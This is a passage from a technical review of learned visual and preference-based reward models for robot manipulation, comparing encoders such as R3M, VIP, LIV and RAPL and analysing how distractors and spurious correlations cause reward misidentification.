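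Comparing a method with itself is safer. Li and colleagues also scrambled the order of the frames, which should lower a good reward because the task no longer unfolds properly. On MetaWorld, DiTaR's average reward fell by 19% to 29%, depending on the kind of scrambling. A modest camera change had about as large an effect. ReWiND did worse by this standard. Two of the three kinds of scrambling changed its average reward by no more than 1.5%, while moving the camera changed it by 59.5%.

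Li and colleagues did not test TCN, R3M, VIP or LIV. ReWiND is the most similar model they tested, because it learns to estimate progress from expert videos, including some played partly backwards, using general-purpose visual features. The large shifts in its reward make it more plausible that a VIP reward would also change when the camera moves. We can't infer the size of that change from ReWiND, because VIP compares each image with a goal image, and some of the effect of a change in viewpoint or lighting could cancel if the goal image changes too.

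### A distractor that the robot can move

Luo and colleagues gave LIV a more demanding test, though they were studying a different question. They looked at robots that open the wrong drawer or stack the wrong cube. The wrong drawer counts as a distractor because opening it is irrelevant to the task.

In one group of experiments, researchers left the policy's main network unchanged and trained a small selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which leads the policy to behave differently. The reward came either from Robometer or from LIV, which compared the last image with the written instruction. Wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of the 20 training runs, which covered two tasks and two learning algorithms. This happened with both rewards. A rule based on how each reward scored the policy's original attempts predicted the changes with a rank correlation of 0.89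 over 26 settings.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a distractor caused one of the four encoders to misdirect a robot. Unlike a patch of sunlight, however, the second drawer looks like the first and the robot can open it, so training can lead the robot to exploit the encoder's error. The experiment also measured what the robot learned to do, but did not isolate how much of LIV's score came from the wrong drawer.

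Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of irrelevant objects on Robometer's scores. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final state, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and rescored them. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successful attempts barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. On the stacking task, the average for wrong-cube attempts fell from 0.67 to 0.01, while that for successful attempts stayed at 0.55. Most of the score given to these failed attempts had therefore come from objects that the instruction didn't name.

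Training on the corrected scores eliminated wrong-cube stacks in the layout where they had multiplied, and task success rose from 19% to 82%. When the researchers moved drawer policies trained on the corrected scores from simulation to a physical arm, 10.8% of trials ended with the wrong drawer open, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original scores. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5% respectively.

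Two controls support the result. Rendering the images a second time without putting the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from putting them back. A cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, also failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge a neighbouring drawer.

### The case for rewarding only objects or dynamics

Narrowing the reward, as Verghese and Atkeson do in one way and Li and colleagues in another, is appealing because researchers can decide what may influence it before training the policy. An encoder trained on frame order has to learn what should influence the reward from video in which the relevant and irrelevant parts often change together.

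The reset experiment by Luo and colleagues is the best-controlled support for the object-based version, because it removed only the irrelevant objects' influence and kept the reward model, the starting policy and the learning algorithm the same. The comparison between VIP and the object-motion reward is less controlled. VIP is one network that accepts any goal photograph, while Verghese and Atkeson train a separate network for each task, for 12 to 48 hours, on human videos of that task. Some of the object-motion reward's advantage may come from this specialisation.

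A separate test removed the object outlines, so that the network predicted the motion of every point in the scene. In the simulated microwave task, this version gave a noisier reward and the robot learned more slowly. Removing the outlines also removed the correction for camera movement in the human videos, so irrelevant objects may not account for all the noise. The result still favours restricting the reward to the outlined objects, and unlike the comparison with VIP, this test keeps the general approach fixed.

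*Dream2Reward* (2026) supports the dynamics-based version. It rewards a robot when the observed motion matches a prediction of what a successful attempt would do next. In a set of 400 real-robot recordings, many failed attempts looked nearly finished before the robot dropped the object or stalled. Rewards based on estimated progress often stayed high afterwards, while the *Dream2Reward* reward fell. A goal-distance reward might also fall after a drop if the encoder captures the object's new position, but it does not separately predict what should happen next.

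Narrowing the reward to the relevant objects requires someone to name them and software to find and follow them. Yang and colleagues point out that rewards based on matching object motion can suffer when something blocks the view or the robot departs from the demonstrated path. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) also cautions that matching motion can accompany a failed task. Under the cosine formula, if a cloth corner moves in the right direction but stops halfway, the robot still earns full reward for every step up to that point and misses only the reward for the remaining steps.

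Outlining the microwave also doesn't guarantee that sunlight won't affect the reward. Verghese and Atkeson's network uses the whole image to predict how the points will move, so a change in lighting could alter the prediction even if the door moves exactly as before. They didn't test this. Their results justify restricting the reward to objects as a remedy for arm fixation, but Luo and colleagues' reset provides better evidence for distractors. The reset works only where a simulator can put the objects back.

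### Estimates that held steady

Some progress estimates have stayed stable when the scene changed, including those from RARM, a method by Yang and colleagues that learns temporal structure from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. The model learns to represent short clips from the same stretch of a video similarly, and to represent them differently from clips of other stretches, other videos and the same stretch played backwards. At deployment, it finds the part of one successful demonstration that best matches the robot's recent frames. The progress estimate rises if the match is strong and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match, and otherwise stays the same.

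A robustness test used a single successful attempt at folding a shirt, with its images digitally altered in four ways: white glare, a green tint, a black box covering part of the picture, and a warped perspective to imitate a misplaced camera. Each altered version was then matched to a different, unaltered demonstration. In all four cases, estimated progress stayed close to a straight line from start to finish. The results are reported as a set of curves, without a figure for the deviation.

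This counts against the idea that learning from time makes a reward fragile. The stability may come from the training, in which Yang and colleagues change the colours and cropping of each clip independently, so the model has to match clips that differ in these respects. R3M and VIP are not trained this way. RARM also starts from a much newer image encoder, DINOv3, which may account for part of the difference.

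The evidence is still thin. It comes from one attempt at one task, and the digital edits don't include a shadow that drifts as the work proceeds, which is the kind of change that frame-order training is least likely to teach a model to ignore. RARM's progress estimate is also designed never to fall, so a distractor could only delay it or push it ahead. RARM's reliability also depends partly on its confidence check, a rule for ignoring the model's doubtful matches. In the comparison of successful and failed folds, removing the check raised the failed fold's reward from half the successful fold's reward to almost twice that reward. A similar rule might help VIP.

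Yang and colleagues included VIP in the comparison of folds but ran only their own method on the altered images.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report another stable progress estimate in *PALM*. Their robot control network predicts its own progress through each part of a task. While the robot was picking up a toy grape, they abruptly changed the lighting twice, and in a separate test they twice added objects near the grape. Each time, the estimate fluctuated slightly and then continued to rise. The network was trained on recordings in which people had marked key moments such as first contact and release, so the estimate isn't based on frame order alone. The robot also didn't use it as a reward for reinforcement learning.

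In a third test, Liu and colleagues moved the grape while the robot was reaching for it, and the estimate again recovered quickly and kept rising. They interpret this as robustness, but moving the grape changes the state of the task, and if it ends up further from the gripper, some progress has been lost. An estimate that only counted seconds would pass all three tests, so the stability may not show that the estimate tracks progress. Counting seconds could also produce Yang and colleagues' straight lines, although their comparison with a failed fold shows that RARM does more than that.

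For this reason, it is better to pair tests as Li and colleagues did. They checked whether the reward stayed the same when they changed the scene, and whether it changed when they disturbed the task. When they repeated frames, so that time passed without progress, DiTaR's reward fell by 26.4% on videos of a real robot, while VIPER's rose by 5.3%.

*DistAL* (2026) provides a further, inconclusive hint that harmless visual changes can affect distance-based rewards. It rewards a robot according to the distance between features of its current situation and their nearest neighbours in a set of stored examples. Its policies performed slightly worse under changed lighting and image noise. The paper notes that this would be expected if the reward penalised visual changes that don't threaten the task, but also that the deficits lie within the variation between repeated runs.

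### The missing measurement

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that changed only the scene and measured how much a reward from TCN, R3M, VIP or LIV changed. Some tests in the original papers are similar, but they also vary the task, the robot or the instruction, or they rely on example curves.

*VIP* (2022) reports that R3M's reward is noisier than VIP's in a smoothness comparison, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of visual distractors, such as a shadow, from that of the robot's own actions, such as an awkward grasp.

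Reports of noisy LIV rewards are also scarce. Ma and colleagues include some failure cases among their examples, and Luo and colleagues report the wrong-object results, but neither group gives a figure for how much LIV's reward changes with lighting, background or camera.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. VIP's trained weights are publicly available, and Yang and colleagues timed it at under 10 milliseconds a frame. A researcher could take recorded attempts, alter the lighting, background or camera as Li and colleagues did, and recompute the distance to an unaltered goal image. Dividing the resulting change by the reward for completing the whole task would give a figure that doesn't depend on the embedding's scale or the reward's zero point. Because an encoder whose output never changed would score perfectly for stability, the recordings should also include attempts in which the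 robot misses the handle or drops the object.

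## Preference-tuned and time-trained encoders compared directly

Restricting a reward to objects or dynamics can correct a time-trained encoder's mistakes without human rankings, so its success doesn't show what rankings add. Tian and colleagues tested what they add by comparing RAPL, R3M and several other encoders on the same simulated robot-arm tasks. RAPL performed best by a wide margin. But the experiments provide more evidence about missed preferences than about distractors, and they don't include TCN, VIP or LIV.

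### Grouping, clutter and a different arm

In the grouping task, a Franka arm has to push two objects into a marked area of a table, and the user wants the objects to travel together. Let d₁ and d₂ be the objects' distances from the goal area and s the distance between them. The ground-truth reward at each moment is

r* = −max(d₁, d₂) − s

If the objects start side by side, 1 unit apart and 4 units from the goal area, the reward is −5. Pushing both halfway raises it to −3. Pushing only one object all the way leaves the other 4 units from the goal area and 4.12 units from the first, so the reward falls to −8.12.

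RAPL tuned its encoder on 150 rankings, which a program produced by sorting random sets of three videos by r*. Its optimal transport reward then used 10 expert videos.

Most of the baselines kept the optimal transport reward and changed only the encoder. Tian and colleagues used R3M and an ImageNet-trained network off the shelf, along with MVP, which learned by filling in hidden patches of video frames. They also tested a version of MVP trained further on images of the task. Another encoder, trained on 500 demonstrations of the task, used temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) to learn to line up the stages of different videos. The training takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in another, and then finds the closest match to that frame in the first video. It penalises the encoder if this last frame comes from a different moment than the starting frame. The remaining baseline, direct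 reward prediction, learned from the same 150 rankings as RAPL.

RAPL reached a success rate of about 70%, roughly matching a policy trained on the true reward. None of the baselines got much above 10% in the same number of training rounds.

The clutter task has two rectangular blocks and four cubes, in red, green and the same blue as the goal area. The user wants the rectangular blocks moved together and doesn't care about colour. The gripper can't push a rectangular block steadily, so the arm has to grasp one and use it to push the other. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, again close to the success rate with the true reward. The baselines, which did not include TCC, again reached about 10% at most.

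When Tian and colleagues transferred the grouping rewards from the Franka to a Kuka arm, RAPL again performed about as well as the true reward, while the baselines scored barely above zero.

The table shows each learned reward's rank correlation with the true reward, averaged over 100 videos.

| Method | Training on the task itself | Franka grouping | Franka clutter | Kuka grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
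| RAPL | 150 rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 150 rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, further trained | Images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MVP | None | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet network | None | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | None | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The averages come without any measure of spread, so small differences among the weaker methods mean little. The table has no row for TCC. The results suggest that time training wasn't the specific cause of failure, because MVP and the ImageNet network, which were never trained on frame order, did about as badly as R3M.

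### What R3M's low scores mean

R3M's reward, with a correlation of 0.03, probably failed to follow both progress and the preference, unless the arm often abandoned an object in the test videos. Suppose the arm in the example above pushes one object into the goal area and then goes back for the other. The true reward is −5 at the start, −6.24 halfway to the first delivery, −8.12 at the first delivery, −4.24 halfway to the second and −1 at the second. A reward that measured only progress would rise throughout, and its rank correlation with the true reward would be 0.6, about the same as RAPL's average. The correlation would be 1 in a video where the objects travel together, and −1 in a video where the arm delivers one object and abandons the other. With equal numbers of all three kinds of video, a pure progress reward would average 0.2, compared with R3M's 0.03.

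The reward formula may be partly responsible for R3M's weak results. An optimal transport reward doesn't have to rise as a task advances. If every frame of the robot's video exactly matched the expert's, the reward would be zero throughout, while the true reward climbed. RAPL's reward did climb in the preferred videos that Tian and colleagues show, perhaps because attempts start from different arrangements and end in similar ones. These experiments never use R3M in a goal-distance reward, so they don't show how well it would have worked there.

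The smoothing in the Sinkhorn algorithm could also have hurt the off-the-shelf encoders. It spreads each frame's weight over several matches, and the spread depends on how the differences in cost compare with a smoothing weight ε. In the simplest case, with two frames in each video, if each correct match costs δ less than a wrong one, the correct matches get this share of the weight:

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/ε))

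If ε is 0.1, a cost difference of 0.5 gives the correct matches 99% of the weight, while a difference of 0.02 gives them 55%. RAPL's training adjusts the embedding through this distance, so it can learn differences large enough to still affect the matching after smoothing. If Tian and colleagues used one value of ε throughout, an encoder that places all frames close together would have lost useful information at this step.

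### Clutter cannot explain the gap

The baselines' success rates were already near zero in the plain grouping task, which has no added distractors, so the clutter task had little chance of revealing any harm from the distractors. The correlations don't show a consistent effect either. R3M's fell from 0.03 to −0.17, but MVP's rose from −0.10 to 0.08.

Direct reward prediction started with a higher correlation, which fell from 0.38 to 0.26. Colour may have contributed to the drop, but so may other changes in the clutter task, which added four objects, required a grasp and changed the true reward. The cubes aren't strictly distractors, because the true reward includes a small penalty for moving them.

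RAPL's correlation hardly changed, which shows that 150 rankings were enough to build a useful reward when irrelevant colours were present. The result doesn't measure RAPL's sensitivity to distractors, because the test never varied colour on its own.

The Kuka test comes a little closer, because a different arm changes the picture without changing what the user wants. In Tian and colleagues' example, the expert video shows a Franka arm and the robot's video shows a Kuka. An encoder that responded strongly to the arm's appearance would score every frame as a poor match. RAPL's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.47, so changing the arm weakened the signal but left most of it intact. The two arms may also move the objects differently, so part of the drop might be unrelated to appearance.

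### Who had the answers

The same formula, r*, ranked RAPL's training videos, supplied the reference for the correlations and defined success. RAPL was therefore trained on 150 examples of the criterion used to evaluate it, while R3M, MVP, TCC and the ImageNet network were given none. This is a fair way to show that a robot can learn from its user, since the user is the proper judge of the result, but it gives RAPL an unfair advantage in a comparison of encoders.

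The encoders trained without rankings still got some information about the preference, because their rewards compared the robot with the expert videos, in which the objects travel together. Direct reward prediction learned from the rankings, but its formula does not use expert videos. Only RAPL used both, so its lead over direct prediction could come partly from the 10 demonstrations.

For direct prediction, Tian and colleagues also checked whether the learning algorithm or the reward was at fault. After 350 rounds of training, the policy scored highly on the learned reward, but its true success remained near zero, so the reward was at fault. They report no such check for R3M or TCC, whose policies might have failed because the reward was misleading or because it was too flat to learn from.

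### How much exposure to the task explains

The best-controlled comparison is between RAPL and the ImageNet network, because RAPL starts from the same kind of network with the same pretraining and uses the same reward formula. Tuning on the rankings raised the correlation by 0.68 in the grouping task, 0.63 in clutter and 0.35 on the Kuka. But the ImageNet network had no training on the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rankings and how much came from seeing the robot, the table and the objects.

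Extra training on task images raised MVP's correlation from −0.10 to 0.19 in the grouping task and from 0.08 to 0.11 in clutter, but not at all on the Kuka. The further-trained version's policies still succeeded about 10% of the time or less. Familiarity with the scene therefore seems to explain some of the gap in correlation on one task and very little elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, because MVP uses a different kind of network from RAPL and its training task, filling in hidden patches, does not favour the objects over the table.

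TCC is the stronger test because it used the same ResNet-18 design as RAPL and had more videos, with 500 demonstrations compared with at most 450 videos behind RAPL's rankings. It still failed, so exposure to the task, even to successful attempts in the right order, evidently wasn't enough.

RAPL's videos also included bad and middling attempts, while TCC's were demonstrations. If the objects travelled together in every demonstration, training on frame order would have done little to make the encoder represent the gap between them. RAPL's advantage might then come partly from training on failed attempts.

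### Why the baselines failed, according to RAPL's authors

Tian and colleagues explain the failures of MVP and TCC separately. They suspect that training MVP to reconstruct pixels leaves it poorly suited to higher-level distinctions, such as whether objects are moving together. They cite an earlier study in which MVP with an optimal transport reward also produced success rates near zero.

The RAPL paper argues that TCC captures only task progress, so it rewards the arm for pushing a single object towards the goal area. In a simpler, two-dimensional simulator, TCC did about as well as RAPL when the task had no preference for pushing the objects together, which supports this explanation.

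This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence from the robot arm. The optimal transport reward compares whole videos, so if TCC encoded both objects' positions, a frame with one object far ahead would have no close match. The explanation works only if TCC discards that information. Tian and colleagues also show how the transport plans match frames in a few example videos. With RAPL, the frames of the expert video line up in order with those of a preferred video but not with those of a disliked one. With TCC, the matches are blurred in both cases. TCC is trained to line up the stages of successful videos, so the blur between two good videos suggests that its training went badly or that the smoothing obscured what it had learned. Failing to capture the preference would not by itself cause that blur.

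They don't offer a separate explanation for R3M.

### The same encoders on a real arm

Tian and colleagues also tested TCC, R3M and MVP in their hardware experiments, all with optimal transport rewards. The table shows their scores alongside RAPL's, again as the share of 15 arrangements in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

| Task | Before tuning | RAPL | TCC | R3M | MVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
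| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Chip bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

RAPL led on every task, but the results do not fully support the claim that time-trained encoders can't capture preferences. On the chip bag, TCC came within one or two attempts of RAPL, even though the user cared about how the robot gripped the bag. TCC and MVP had the same average score, so again there is no sign that training on frame order is worse than other training without preferences.

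Tuning with R3M's reward made the policy clearly worse on two of the tasks. On the chip bag task, the tuned policy satisfied the user in one or two arrangements, compared with six before tuning. An uninformative reward could cause this drop by favouring bad grips at random, so the result doesn't show that R3M consistently gave bad grips higher scores.

### Later comparisons

A limited search found no later study that compares TCN, VIP or LIV with an encoder tuned on human rankings. Verghese and Atkeson compared VIP with a reward that uses no rankings. Other studies provide some of the missing evidence.

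*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared R3M, VIP and LIV with a model trained on preferences between videos. Scripted controllers in MetaWorld supplied expert attempts, attempts that stopped halfway and random motion. The model learned from 45 tasks to score better attempts above worse ones and was tested on five others. No person ranked the videos, so Liang and colleagues list the training data as automatically generated video orderings. These orderings concern progress. VLP also outputs a score instead of measuring distances, so it resembles direct reward prediction more than RAPL.

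Liu, Bai and colleagues trained policies directly on the time-trained encoders' rewards. They also used those rewards to label the better clip in each of 100 pairs, then trained a new reward function on the labels. The table gives averages over the five test tasks, in percent.

| Source of reward | Pairs labelled correctly | Success with direct rewards | Success with labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
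| R3M | 85.0 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| VIP | 66.8 | 59.4 | 51.9 |
| LIV | 62.2 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| VLP | 97.4 | – | 71.0 |

R3M went from the worst of the three time-trained encoders to the best when its rewards were used only to compare clips. Its reward may be erratic from step to step but still give better attempts a higher total. The change in rank is direct evidence that the form of the reward can affect how encoders rank, and it makes R3M's failure under optimal transport harder to interpret.

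VLP had the highest average in both comparisons, but the margin is hard to interpret. Labels computed from the true reward produced an average success rate of 62.9%, 8 points below VLP and only 2.5 above R3M. The researchers suggest that MetaWorld's own reward may describe some tasks poorly. More accurate labels didn't reliably produce better policies. On the tap task, LIV's labels were 97% correct and led to 62.3% success, while VLP's were all correct and led to 51.1%.

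R3M's 85% also calls for some caution. The experiment used R3M's text score, which the LIV paper found to reward changes in the picture whatever the instruction. An expert attempt at closing a drawer may change the picture more than an unfinished one, so R3M could label many pairs correctly without recognising the task. VLP, unlike the other encoders, had trained on thousands of videos from the same simulator.

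The study also reports correlations with the true reward of 0.41 for R3M, 0.39 for VIP and 0.07 for LIV. The 0.72 it reports for VLP is a correlation with preference labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the other three.

### Rankings with a plain distance

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tried RAPL's kind of ranking without optimal transport. In their two-dimensional simulator, an agent pushes three blocks into a zone, and the true reward depends only on how many blocks are in the zone. They tuned a ResNet-18 on sets of three videos that a program had ranked, then rewarded the agent according to its distance from an average goal embedding.

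The resulting policy did about as badly as one trained with a simple detector of goal images. Direct reward prediction with 5,000 pairwise comparisons did much better. TCC trained only on successful videos did best, beating even the true reward.

This result is a reason not to credit RAPL's success to its encoder alone. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the plain distance or the varied quality of their videos may explain it. Their loss may be another cause. As printed, it trains the encoder to place the middle video closer to the best than to the worst. This is wrong if the three videos have rewards of 10, 3 and 2, because the middle reward is closer to the worst. RAPL only requires the middle video to be closer to the best than the worst video is.

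When Mattson and colleagues trained TCC on videos of mixed quality, performance collapsed, and the agent couldn't bring a single block close to the zone. They restored much of the performance by sorting the same videos into 18 groups by quality and lining up frames only within each group. TCC could therefore make use of failed attempts, but only when they came with a rough label of quality. Those labels take far less effort to produce than thousands of comparisons, and they leave the frame-order loss unchanged.

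Agreement with the true reward predicted success poorly in these tests. TCC scored higher on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that here compares whole videos, with the mixed videos (0.61) than with the sorted ones (0.52), but only the sorted version trained a good policy. RAPL's table compares frames within a video, so the problem may not apply there in exactly the same way, but it is a reason to give the success rates more weight than the correlations.

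### Time-trained losses with the same data

R3M also had no training on the simulator before the RAPL comparison. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much that could matter in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They trained copies of SigLIP2, a network that matches images with text, on 132 expert recordings from MetaWorld. Each copy used a different loss, including versions of the TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV losses. They then tested the copies on three tasks left out of the training. Each copy had to identify which of two moments from random or flawed attempts had the higher true reward.

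The original network was right 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training with R3M's loss raised this to 66.4%, and with TCN's to 65.9%. The two versions of VIP's loss reached 58.1% and 56.1%, and LIV's 52.1%. The best result, 68.9%, came from a simple loss that places later frames closer to the written goal than earlier ones.

A small set of recordings from the right simulator can thus add almost 20 percentage points to a network trained with R3M's loss. R3M might still not have caught up with RAPL, since the recordings contain no preference about how to do the task. But an off-the-shelf encoder is a poor measure of what an encoder can learn from frame order. The losses also rank differently than in the VIP paper, where VIP gave a much better reward than R3M. Roy and colleagues changed the network, the data and the type of goal, so their results don't overturn that finding.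 Their results do make it risky to treat R3M as a stand-in for VIP.

### Missing control runs

The most useful addition would be a robot-arm experiment that varies the training signal and the reward formula separately. One encoder would learn from frame order and the other from rankings, both starting from the same network and training on the same videos, including the bad ones. Each would supply both a goal-distance reward and an optimal transport reward. Tian and colleagues tested only optimal transport on the arm, and Mattson and colleagues tested only goal distance, in a different simulator.

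None of these studies tuned R3M or VIP itself on human rankings, so they don't show whether rankings would remove a time-trained encoder's faults.

It would also help to report separately how often both objects reached the goal area in any manner. The published success rates don't show whether R3M's policies delivered the objects one at a time, which would mean they missed a preference, or delivered nothing, which would mean the reward failed at something more basic.

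Testing distractor sensitivity would require rendering the clutter videos again with the colours swapped and every movement unchanged. Comparing the rewards before and after the swap would show whether training on preference rankings makes an encoder less sensitive to colour than training on frame order does. The success rates and correlations cannot establish this.

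## Whether human rankings remove distractors or introduce new ones

A ranking records which video a person preferred but not why, so rankings can train an encoder to ignore a distractor only if the distractor varies across the ranked videos independently of what the person likes. If most of the preferred videos in RAPL's clutter task had happened to contain red blocks, the encoder could have learned from the rankings to respond to red.

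### One video that breaks the link

Suppose an owner compares four videos of a robot carrying a cup past an espresso machine. In the two she prefers, the cup goes round the machine and a red cube is on the counter. In the other two, the cup goes over the machine and the cube is blue. A reward model gives each video *a* points for going round and *b* points for a red cube, so each preferred video scores *a* + *b* higher than each rejected one. If *a* + *b* is 4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each of her choices a probability of 0.98, whether the points all go to the route, all go to the cube or are split between them. Comparing more videos of the same two kinds would not determine how to divide the points.

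The owner then watches a fifth video, in which the cup goes round the machine and the cube is blue. She prefers it to both rejected videos, which score lower by *a* alone. The probability of her choice is 0.98 if all four points go to the route, 0.88 if they are split evenly and 0.50 if they all go to the cube, so training moves points from the cube to the route.

These comparisons don't quite rule out a reward for the cube. If training can raise both numbers, a model with *a* = 4 and *b* = 4 also fits every comparison, because none of them makes the owner choose between the route and the cube. For that, she has to rank the fifth video above one in which the cup goes over the machine and the cube is red. The margin is then *a* − *b*, so any points for the cube make her choice less probable under the model.

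### An arm that learned to spin

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Jeremy Tien and colleagues, tests the extent of this problem in three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

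The researchers trained an expert on each task's true reward, then produced worse attempts by making some or all of its actions random. A program compared every pair of attempts by their true reward, without error. A small network learned to predict the reward from these comparisons. Its input was the simulator's values for positions, joint angles and forces, so poor vision can't explain the results.

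The table gives percentages. Accuracy is the share of new pairs that the network ranked correctly after training on 52,326 comparisons. The other columns show how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Task | Accuracy | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
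| Feeding | 97.6 | 5.7 | 43.7 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

With the most data, all three learned rewards were higher for the failing policies than for the policies trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failures. On Reacher, the failing policies scored 45.0 and the others scored 3.4.

The Reacher network received 13 numbers, of which only five affect the true reward: three for the gap between fingertip and target, and two for the effort at the joints. The other eight describe the joints' angles and speeds and the target's location. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed these distractors step by step, and the improvement was drastic once all of them were removed.

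With the distractors left in, the arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training attempts, faster joints were associated with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Such a weight does little harm at ordinary speeds, but its effect grows with speed. A weight of 0.1, for example, would change the score by at most 0.5 for speeds between 0 and 5, but would add 10 at every step for a speed of 100. The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test pairs, but those pairs contained nothing like the spinning that training later produced.

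The paper calls the joint readings distractors, but rewarding the arm's own movement is arm fixation. The result is therefore stronger evidence that human rankings can cause arm fixation than that they can make a reward sensitive to lighting.

Removing distractors did not help with Feeding, because the main error involved a relevant measurement, the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly every training attempt, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a smaller gap. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

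### What more comparisons fixed

More data improved results considerably on Feeding but hardly at all on Itch Scratching. On Reacher, success rose slightly, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest set to −42.7 with the largest. Extra attempts from the same source mostly repeat the same coincidences, as in the cube example.

The learned reward did improve with data on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the policy trained on it above the expert, but with 52,326 it scored the expert higher. The policy still succeeded only a third of the time, though here the researchers attribute the failures to the reinforcement learning.

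For Itch Scratching, using a larger network and removing the distractors also did not work. Performance rose sharply only when the network received a ready-made signal for whether a scratch had occurred. The network already had the positions and forces that define a scratch, but it had not learned to combine them.

One remedy is to have the judge rank the spinning arm, and the researchers tried a version of this over 50 rounds. In each round, they compared 10 attempts by the latest policy with one another and with the old attempts, then continued training the reward and the policy. Success stayed low even though accuracy stayed high. The test, which they describe as preliminary, shows that adding a video that breaks one link may not be enough when a policy can find another.

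When a simulated judge mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, mostly close calls, test accuracy barely fell, but the policies performed much worse. Adding more of these noisy comparisons seemed to lower performance further, and the combination of noise and distractors was especially damaging.

Some later work asks people for more than a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that should favour a large blue box but picks a small red one, because colour was correlated with size in its training comparisons. In the paper's method, people give a reason with each choice, and the model's representation of the attempt is trained to match the text of that reason. A reason such as "because it is larger" serves the same purpose as the fifth video, without anyone having to record one. The method significantly reduced the confusion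 compared with the best existing methods.

### RAPL's attention maps

Tian and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they trained a network to predict rewards directly from images. They made heat maps showing which parts of the image contributed most to each network's embedding. With 150 rankings, the direct predictor's embedding depended heavily on the robot arm and the background. With 300, it depended slightly more on the objects but still heavily on the arm. RAPL's embedding, with 150 rankings, depended mainly on the objects, the point of contact and the goal area. The results were similar for images of the Kuka arm, which neither network was trained on.

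The maps are suggestive but weak evidence. They cover two images for each combination of method and robot. Tian and colleagues made them by applying the network's last layer at every position in the image and averaging its outputs into one brightness value. Outputs of +5 and −5 at the same spot would average to zero, so a dark area may still matter. An area may also be bright without mattering much, since a goal area that looks the same in every frame can't help much to distinguish good frames from bad ones.

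The policies also improved only slightly with 300 rankings. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL outperformed direct prediction by 75% with half the data. They can't mean percentage points, because RAPL succeeded only about 70% of the time. If they mean that RAPL's success rate was 1.75 times as high, direct prediction reached about 40%. If they mean that direct prediction's rate was 75% lower, it reached about 18%, which better fits their description of a slight improvement, since the earlier rate was roughly 10%. Either way, RAPL did much better, and they didn't test whether several thousand rankings would close the gap.

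### Whether tuning the encoder escapes the problem

On the original four videos, RAPL's loss is also the same whether an encoder tracks the route or the red cube. Suppose an encoder outputs one number, with a weight of *w* on the route and 1 − *w* on the cube's colour. The two preferred videos are at a distance of 0 from each other and 1 from the rejected ones, whatever *w* is. If the owner ranks a red-cube video first, the fifth video second and a rejected one third, the probability of that ranking is 0.73 when *w* is 1 and 0.50 when *w* is 0. Tuning an encoder therefore depends on the same kind of variation in the videos as predicting a reward. With about 16,400 adjustable weights and 150 rankings, many different encoders could fit the rankings.

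The mistake may still do less harm in RAPL, because its reward is capped at zero. The Reacher arm could keep raising its score by spinning faster, but under RAPL a spinning arm would look unlike the expert videos and lose reward, unless the encoder ignored the difference. A robot that took the right route past a blue cube would also lose reward if the expert's cube was red and the encoder still responded to the cube's colour.

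In simulation, Tian and colleagues also gave RAPL the advantage of error-free rankings and an even spread of rewards. An even spread doesn't guarantee that colour or lighting varies independently of the reward, but it probably helped RAPL rely less on the arm's position. A pool with many partly successful attempts to group the objects is likely to include some in which the arm reaches the goal area with only one object, and these show that the arm's position doesn't earn the reward.

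Favourable data can't fully explain the difference, though, because direct prediction failed with the same 150 rankings and the Reacher network failed with error-free comparisons of varied attempts. RAPL's expert videos and restricted reward probably account for some of it.

In the hardware tests, RAPL worked when a real person supplied the rankings, which presumably contained some mistakes. But the robot didn't learn by trial and error in those tests, so it had no chance to discover the equivalent of spinning. Tian and colleagues (2023) left robustness to noisy feedback for future work.

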